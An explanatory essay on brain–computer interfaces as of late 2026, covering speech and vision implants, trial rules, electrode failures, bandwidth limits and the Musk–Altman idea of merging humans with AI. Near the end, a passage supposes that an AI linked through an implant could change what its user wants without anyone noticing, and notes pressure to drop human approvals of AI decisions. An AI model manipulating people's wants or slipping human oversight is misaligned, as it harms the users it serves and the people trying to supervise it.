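People can also use a BCI to talk to an AI assistant. The Mandarin team built a prototype that sends intended speech to other systems, so a user can address an assistant by trying to say the request. Harrell could paste his decoded words into a chatbot. In either case, the assistant receives text, as it would from a keyboard, and the user reads or hears the reply.

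### Sending information into the brain

Reading from the brain tolerates more error than writing to it. A decoder can combine hundreds of noisy signals, and a language model can correct many of the decoder's mistakes. An electrode that delivers current activates many of the neurons around it at once, whatever their normal roles. Researchers also don't know which patterns of activity would represent most of what a person might want to perceive, let alone a sentence or an idea.

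Restoring vision with a brain implant is difficult. Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see phosphenes, small spots of light. In a Spanish study published in 2021, surgeons implanted 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex for six months. She could recognize some letters and find the edges of objects but did not see a normal picture.

Neuralink wants to go further with a vision device called Blindsight. In 2025, the industry newsletter Neurotech Reports described Neuralink's new stimulation chip as having 1,680 channels. If every channel produced a separate spot of light, the user would see a picture of about 41 by 41 dots, roughly the detail of a small computer icon. The real picture would probably be less detailed, because neighboring spots can merge. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists the vision trial as upcoming and the trials for controlling devices and restoring speech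 as active.

Touch feedback is also crude but already useful. At the University of Pittsburgh, a paralyzed man controlled a robotic arm through one set of electrodes while another set stimulated the part of his brain that handles touch. From the sensations, he could tell when the hand had made contact and how firmly it was gripping. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

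Cochlear implants, the most successful devices for sending information to the brain, stimulate the nerve that runs from the ear rather than the brain itself. More than a million people have received one. They work partly because the nerve is laid out by pitch, so engineers know roughly what each electrode will sound like, and because the user's brain learns over months to interpret the new signals. Deep brain stimulation, a common treatment for Parkinson's disease, puts electrodes inside the brain, but it suppresses faulty activity rather than conveying information.

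A cochlear implant delivers sound, which the user still has to listen to and understand. No existing device can put a fact or a skill directly into someone's memory.

### Who can get an implant

China was the first country to let doctors use an invasive BCI outside a trial. In March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, an implant from Neuracle Medical Technology, for clinical use (Chu, 2026, *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*). NEO is invasive in that it requires surgery, but its eight electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain and do not enter the tissue. In earlier trials, people with spinal cord injuries used it to control a robotic glove and grasp objects. Its approval is a commercial milestone for BCIs, but it performs far below the best experimental systems.

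Neuralink's implant is still experimental. In November 2026 the company said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, which it called the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the large, late-stage study that a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, people with ALS may be eligible, but the announcement didn't give the trial's size or length. A successful trial would not guarantee approval.

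Neuralink also said it had worked with more than 30 participants, up from the seven that Neurotech Reports counted in 2025. They include patients in Britain. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* describes a study there at hospitals in London and Newcastle.

The rules for joining these trials are strict. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *VOICE* lists the criteria for Neuralink's speech trial, which has six places and isn't open to healthy people. Applicants must be adults with severely impaired speech and weakened arms, caused by ALS, the related disease primary lateral sclerosis, a stroke or a spinal cord injury. They must be able to communicate in English, have a stable caregiver and have a life expectancy of at least a year. The trial excludes people who have a high risk of surgical complications, have poorly controlled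 epilepsy or diabetes, or need MRI scans.

### What fails over time, and what nobody knows yet

Implanted electrodes can move after surgery. Neuralink's implant carries its electrodes on flexible threads, each thinner than a hair. Some of these threads slipped out of the brain of its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, within weeks of his surgery in January 2024. The company announced this in May, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Arbaugh later said that about 85% of the threads had come loose, as the magazine's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports. Neuralink considered placing the threads deeper in later patients.

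Arbaugh continued to control a cursor with the device after engineers rewrote the software to get more from the remaining electrodes. In the second recipient, 39% of the electrodes were working soon after surgery, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an electrode picks up spikes only if an active neuron is very close to it. Neuralink said that no threads had retracted in that person.

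After more than 19 months, over 90% of the stiffer electrodes on each of Harrell's chips could still detect spikes, and the pattern of activity when he spoke had stayed similar. But wires run from the chips to connectors fixed to his skull, and infection could enter through the opening in his skin. A caregiver spends about 20 minutes each day connecting the equipment. It includes four computers, fills a wheeled rack, and is too bulky to use away from home.

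A user's condition also affects performance. Harrell's accuracy varied with tiredness, and ALS gets worse over time. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) lists the next steps as testing the system in more people and making it smaller, tougher and easier to carry.

The greatest weakness in the evidence is that it comes from so few people. Each row in the table of speech results describes a single participant, and three of the seven rows are about Harrell. He may have had unusually good electrode positions or unusual patience. Research teams and companies are also more likely to publicize participants who do well, so the published results probably overestimate what a typical patient could expect.

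Neuralink's speech trial could help with this because it should eventually have six participants. Its main purpose is to count medical problems in the first year after surgery, and speech performance is a secondary measure. Syfrah (2025), which copies the official registry entry, shows that Neuralink does not plan to share individual participants' data, so other researchers could not check how the company calculated its error rates or whether one excellent user raised the average. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* gives October 31, 2029 as the legal deadline for reporting the results.

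## Could brain–computer interfaces merge people with AI?

Some people in Silicon Valley expect BCIs to do much more than restore lost speech. They think that implants, or some gentler successor, will join human minds to AI closely enough for people to keep pace with it. This merger claim often gets mixed up with two more modest ones:

| Claim | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
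| AI makes BCIs better | Decoders that learn from data | Already true |
| BCIs give faster access to AI | An interface that beats talking and typing | True for some people who can't speak or move, but not for most people |
| A person and an AI form one mind that keeps pace with AGI | Thoughts that pass in both directions, fast enough that the AI doesn't have to wait | No device comes close |

In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users intend from "limited and noisy signals", and BCIs to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Neither implies that people will merge with AI. A better decoder makes an implant a better input device, but its user is still a person using a machine.

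Neuralink's implant only lets its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, control a cursor, so he would still need a chat window to talk to AI. Journalists sometimes blur the difference between controlling a computer this way and merging with AI. Vance's magazine story about Arbaugh, *The Merge*, says that he, unlike people who talk to AI through chat windows, would have it "fused right into his brain".

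### What supporters of a merger expect

Elon Musk made the fullest case for a merger in 2017, soon after he co-founded Neuralink. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* quotes him at length. Musk argued that people are already cyborgs, because their phones and computers give them abilities that nobody had twenty years earlier. But he saw their connection to these devices as the weak point, because people typing with two thumbs put out information very slowly. He thought a direct link to the brain could improve this "by many orders of magnitude".

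He also thought that AI would far surpass human intelligence and that nobody could stop its development. If people could communicate with it only slowly, he thought, it was "just going to go by itself, because it's too slow to talk to". He also worried that a separate AI might have goals that conflict with ours. Musk's solution was to make the AI part of the person, as a "digital tertiary layer" on top of the limbic system, which handles emotions and drives, and the cortex, which handles reasoning. If this layer solved a problem, you would feel that you had solved it yourself. He hoped that billions of these human–AI pairs would make decisions about the future together.

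In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant, so he would rather have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else." His idea of a merger is much looser than Musk's. He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and algorithms shape what they feel, and he said it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that befriending a chatbot isn't a true merger. If it were, the claim would be nearly impossible to disprove, and nobody would need a BCI. In June 2025, Altman still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

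In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil predicts that microscopic robots will connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, but nobody has built such a robot.

Altman is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, a research company that launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Another founder, Alex Blania, calls a device that helps people use very capable AI "equally important as AGI itself", according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Blania and his colleagues consulted many scientists and concluded that no existing approach would produce such a device. He expects the work to take many years.

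### How much information can a person send?

Musk's case depends on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry each second. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers, as in the game Twenty Questions, are enough to pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰).

Text contains less information than it seems to. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. At five characters per word, Neuralink's reported speed of 75 words per minute comes to:

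75 × 5 × 1 ÷ 60 = 6.25 bits per second

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Casey Harrell's implant, average home use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's speech result, October 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13.3 |

Counting the space after each word as a sixth character raises every figure by a fifth, to 7.5 for Neuralink and 16 for speech. Either way, the implant carries a little under half as much as speech, so a healthy person can give an AI instructions faster by talking to it.

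*Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces*, a 2021 review, put commercial implants at under 3 bits per second. Implants may well catch up with speech, but they could go far beyond it only if people form thoughts much faster than they can say them.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people have no such supply. They collected measurements from almost a century of experiments, games and competitions, and concluded that human behavior runs at roughly 10 bits per second:

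| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards (world record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The Rubik's Cube is the most useful of these for judging Musk's argument, because the competition separates taking in information from acting on it. A contestant studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, while hardly moving. Contestants tend to split their time about equally between inspecting the cube and solving it, but inspection should be far quicker if slow hands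 were the main limit.

Zheng and Meister use "the Musk illusion" to describe the feeling that our inner life is much richer than anything we can express. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which makes it feel as though they could have them all at once, but people have only one thought at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of a brain–computer interface, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

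### Objections to the ten-bit limit

Ten bits per second is a round number, and the estimates behind it vary widely. One study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, three times the figure above. It measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before, whereas in Shannon's estimate the reader can use much more of the context, which makes the text more predictable. The choice of method therefore changes the result by a factor of about three. Still, the highest figure in the table is only 50 bits per second, and Musk hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

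The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raise a more basic objection, summarized in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026). They argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the nervous system. Including it would raise the total enormously but wouldn't help the merger claim much, because an AI would learn very little about what someone was thinking from the signals that keep them upright. Sauerbrei told the New York Times that Zheng and Meister's argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer 2024).

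People may also have a faster stream of plans and ideas that never shows up in behavior. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, treats this as an open question, because every measurement so far comes from people who act through an ordinary body. But he doubts that the hidden stream is orders of magnitude faster. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, but the timing of their rhythms barely changed, perhaps because the brain had to coordinate with muscles that work at much the same speed in every species. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

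Mental images are probably the best case for a faster connection. Musk gave the example of a bouquet of flowers, which he could picture clearly but would need many words to describe. Zheng and Meister would reply that such pictures contain less detail than we think. People feel that they see sharp detail everywhere, yet if they fix their eyes on one letter of a page, they can make out only a few letters on each side. Someone who pictures a bouquet may also be unable to say how many petals the third flower has. Still, a device that could send a rough shape or a melody straight from the imagination would save artists and designers a lot of time, even at only a few dozen bits per second.

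Matt Angle, who heads the implant company Paradromics, accepts the low numbers but still wants implants to record far more data. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera. A license plate contains only a few characters, but the camera needs a sharp picture to read them. He adds that people care about experience as well as output, since telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. These are good reasons to build better BCIs for people who have lost movement or sight, but they don't show that BCIs would make anyone think faster. Angle concedes that if the mind is slower than the body, our thinking may be the best candidate for replacement.

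### How long would it take to reach a million channels?

In 2017 Neuralink's team said that an interface that could really change the world would record one million neurons simultaneously. The company's implant has roughly 1,000 recording channels. Going from 1,000 to one million takes about ten doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) reports that later recordings had kept to this rate. The newest measured doubling times, from *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), are 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, in which researchers watch neurons light up as they become active.

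| Doubling time | Basis | Time for ten doublings | A million channels by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 74 years | 2100 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's later estimate | 60 years | 2087 |
| 5.2 years | Electrodes, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 52 years | 2079 |
| 2 years | Hypothetical | 20 years | 2047 |
| 1.6 years | Imaging, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 16 years | 2043 |

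The imaging rate is a poor guide to human implants. Imaging usually requires animals whose neurons carry a gene that makes them glow, and a microscope aimed through a window into the brain. The electrode rate may also be too optimistic, because it comes from record-breaking experiments, and nine of the ten largest used research probes called Neuropixels. A device for people has to last for years in the body, and its maker has to prove it is safe.

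The trend could change, though, and investors now put far more money into BCIs than they did in 2011. Wait But Why hoped for a breakthrough that would double the number of recorded neurons every 18 months, as happened with transistors on computer chips. Starting from about 500 neurons in 2017, that pace would have led to a million in 2034. Human implants would already be recording more than 40,000. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, wrote in an online comment that he expects electrode devices that could be in people within five years to have hundreds or thousands of channels, or tens of thousands at best. His company is working on an alternative to electrodes, so he has a commercial reason to stress their limits.

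Even a million channels would not make a person a thousand times more expressive. Neuralink's implant has about four times as many electrodes as Harrell's, but the speed Neuralink reported is only a third higher than Harrell's average. The two systems use different decoders and the comparison involves only two people, but it fits Jiang's expectation that early gains will be large and later ones small. Extra channels mainly make the decoder more accurate, and even a perfect decoder would produce only 160 words per minute for someone who composes at that speed.

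Jiang adds that the user has to choose what counts as a message. The brain may prepare a word and then drop it, or react to something the person is only reading. As implants detect more of this activity, they will pick up more words and impulses that the user never meant to express. Somebody has to filter these out, and if the user does it, the connection is again no faster than the user's attention.

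### Nick Bostrom's objections and the replies to them

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought BCIs were unlikely to lead to superhuman intelligence. His simplest objection is that a healthy person would face the risks of brain surgery for benefits that a screen and keyboard already mostly provide. Someone who can't speak may accept the risks seen in the BrainGate trials, but few office workers would.

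Merge Labs hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. Its founders want to observe neurons with ultrasound, which can reach many centimeters into the brain, while current implants reach only a few millimeters. Norman says ultrasound can pick out details about a tenth of a millimeter across. That is impressive at such a depth, but a cube of visual cortex that size contains around a hundred neurons. Existing ultrasound methods also mostly track blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by a second or more. The company therefore wants to add proteins to neurons that would make their activity directly visible to ultrasound.

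Getting those proteins into the brain would presumably require gene therapy. Core Memory notes that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that making enough of one for an adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first devices might still need surgery, since they could sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain.

Another approach uses living cells to make the connections. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain. Over several weeks, the cells grow fibers into the tissue and connect with the neurons there. Engineers can modify the new cells to glow when active, so a camera can read their activity, and to respond to light, so a lamp can send signals into the brain.

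The design has partly worked in mice. Eleven mice trained to change the pitch of a tone with their grafted neurons did better than chance, as a group, by the third day. Sending information into the brain was harder, and only three of seven mice learned to respond to light shone on the graft. Science Corporation, which two of the patent's inventors founded, has tried a similar device with about 90,000 mouse neurons, and five of nine mice learned to report when the light was on. A mouse that reports whether a light is on has received at most one bit, however many neurons the device contains. The company hopes to test a device in a person by about March 2028.

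Bostrom's second objection, that getting data into the brain is not the bottleneck, would apply even if surgery were safer. The eyes already send the brain something like ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specializes in interpreting them. More data would not help people think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too.

Musk's answer is to send ideas instead of raw data. He describes speech as crude compression, in which one person squeezes a thought into words and the listener has to guess what it was. He suggested that two people with implants could have "uncompressed direct conceptual communication". A person could receive an idea from an AI in the same way.

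Bostrom doubts that this could work because brains don't store ideas in a common format. Each person's idea of a bouquet depends on connections formed over their own lifetime, so the same pattern of activity would mean something else, or nothing, in another brain. One possible reply is that AI could learn to translate between brains. Harrell's decoder quickly learned his patterns, and a system trained on two people's patterns might convert one person's into the other's.

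But the researchers could train Harrell's decoder because they knew which sentence he was trying to say. With a wordless idea, nobody can supply the right answer to train on. Translating the idea into the second brain is harder still, because nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to produce it. Jiang points out that skills are a problem too, because a pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, so a copy of it would not let anyone else play. He leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts or abstract concepts into a brain.

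Wait But Why describes four levels of access to knowledge, worked out with Ramez Naam, a technologist who writes novels about brain implants. At the first level, you ask a question in your head and the answer appears as text in your mind's eye. At the second, you ask and simply know the answer, as if you had remembered it. At the third, you know it as soon as you want to, without asking. At the fourth, you understand something deeply, as if you had read all of *Moby-Dick* and formed opinions about it. Naam thought all four were possible eventually, but that the fourth would take a very long time, if it ever happened. A merger would need at least some of the higher levels, because the first would be little more than a phone screen inside the head.

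Bostrom's last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that an implant that did the difficult thinking itself would have to be an AGI, and an AGI would work just as well outside the skull. Supporters of a merger therefore have to argue that the connection would change whose interests the AI serves.

### Would a merger make AI safer?

Musk and Altman both think that merging with AI would protect people from it, because an AI that is part of you has no reason to turn against you. Musk adds that spreading AI among billions of people would stop any one person from dominating the rest, because people with equal powers can keep each other in check.

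The difference in speed between people and AI makes merging them hard. Suppose an AI can finish a job in one minute, making 60 decisions along the way. If a person takes five seconds to approve each decision, the job takes six minutes. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it could finish alone in six seconds, but with approvals the job would still take just over five minutes. A company that skipped the approvals would then be about 50 times faster than one that kept them. As AI improved, keeping a person involved would slow the work by a larger factor.

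Zheng and Meister similarly expect that once the last human driver retires, engineers could redesign roads for machines that think much faster, and people would have to keep off them, as snails should keep off highways. When Wait But Why raised this difference in thinking speed with Musk, he agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called more bandwidth "directionally correct".

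A person can direct a faster AI by setting the goals and letting it work out the rest, as a manager who can't check every detail does with staff. Ten bits per second is plenty for that. But this is safe only if the AI reliably does what the person intends, which is the problem that merging was supposed to solve. People can direct a reliable AI by talking to it, and an implant gives them no obvious way to correct one that isn't reliable.

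Musk's comparison with the limbic system is a better defense. The cortex is much better at reasoning than the limbic system, yet it spends a lot of effort on getting the food, comfort and company that the limbic system drives people to seek. Perhaps an AI layer could serve the cortex in the same way. However, the two parts of the brain evolved together, and neither can survive without the other. An AI would be trained separately and could run without the person. The cortex also sometimes works against the limbic system's drives, as when people diet or use contraception.

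A connection that lets an AI put ideas into someone's mind would also let it change what that person wants. Altman complains in his essay that algorithms already determine how people feel, and those algorithms reach people only through screens. A badly designed AI, or a hacker, could do far more through an implant. The person and the AI might then agree about everything because the AI had changed the person's mind, perhaps without anyone noticing, including that person.

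People would also depend on whoever maintained the device. Zheng and Meister report that the main manufacturers of retinal implants went out of business and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes. A company that controlled the software in millions of brains would have the kind of concentrated power that Musk wants to prevent. The first people to merge might also have it if the technology were expensive and everyone else had to wait.

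BCIs might make AI a little safer even without merging people with it. Jiang writes that better implants could detect error signals, among other things, so an AI might notice that its user thinks something has gone wrong before the user says so. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more broadly that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without closer links to machines. Faster feedback would help people supervise AI, but the AI would still have to act on it.

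### Could a merger come before AGI?

For Musk's plan to work, the merger can't come long after AGI. He told Wait But Why that people should not develop digital superintelligence "too far before" they can merge with it. So far, BCIs have mostly arrived later than he and others predicted:

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | A cap that reads sentences from the brain at 100 words per minute | 2019 | Facebook stopped work on it in 2021 |
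| Musk, 2017 | A product for people with severe brain injuries | About 2021 | Neuralink's implant is still experimental |
| Musk, 2019 | Implants in paralyzed people | End of 2020 | January 2024 |
| Musk, 2017 | Implants that people without disabilities can use | 2025–2027 | Not yet |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2017 | Some progress towards "thinking things to computers" | 2042 | Already met |
| Naam, 2017 | People start getting implants for reasons other than disability | Perhaps not until about 2067 | Not yet |

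The Facebook claim comes from MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, and Musk's hope for 2020 comes from *Wiring the Brain for AI*. Zuckerberg's standard was so low that meeting it would be hard to count as a success.

In 2017 Musk forecast that implants would be available to people without disabilities in eight to ten years, but he warned that this depended on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. Neuralink has only just announced its pivotal trial in patients, so even spring 2027, the end of his range, now looks too early. In 2019 he expected the first human implant within about a year and a half, and it took four and a half years. If his 2017 forecast also takes three times as long, healthy people will be able to get implants between 2041 and 2047. This estimate is weak because it relies on one earlier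 delay, and a consumer implant would still fall far short of merging people with AI.

Most AGI forecasts are earlier than that. The median Metaculus forecast for general AI is 2030, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If either forecast is roughly right, there is almost no chance that people will merge with AI before AGI arrives. Even Kurzweil, who is unusually optimistic about brain interfaces, expects human-level AI by 2029 but doesn't expect brains to connect to the cloud until the 2030s.

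If the slower forecasts are right, brain implants will have more time to develop before AGI arrives. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task. Implants would reach a million channels in about the same year if the number of channels doubled every two years, but so far it has grown less than half as fast. Scientists would also have to learn how to send ideas into the brain and show that healthy people could safely live with the device.

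AGI might speed up work on brain–computer interfaces. An AI better than any neuroscientist could design new devices and might discover how the brain represents ideas, which makes a merger more plausible after AGI than before it. But testing whether an implant still works safely after ten years in a human brain would take ten years, even with AGI's help.
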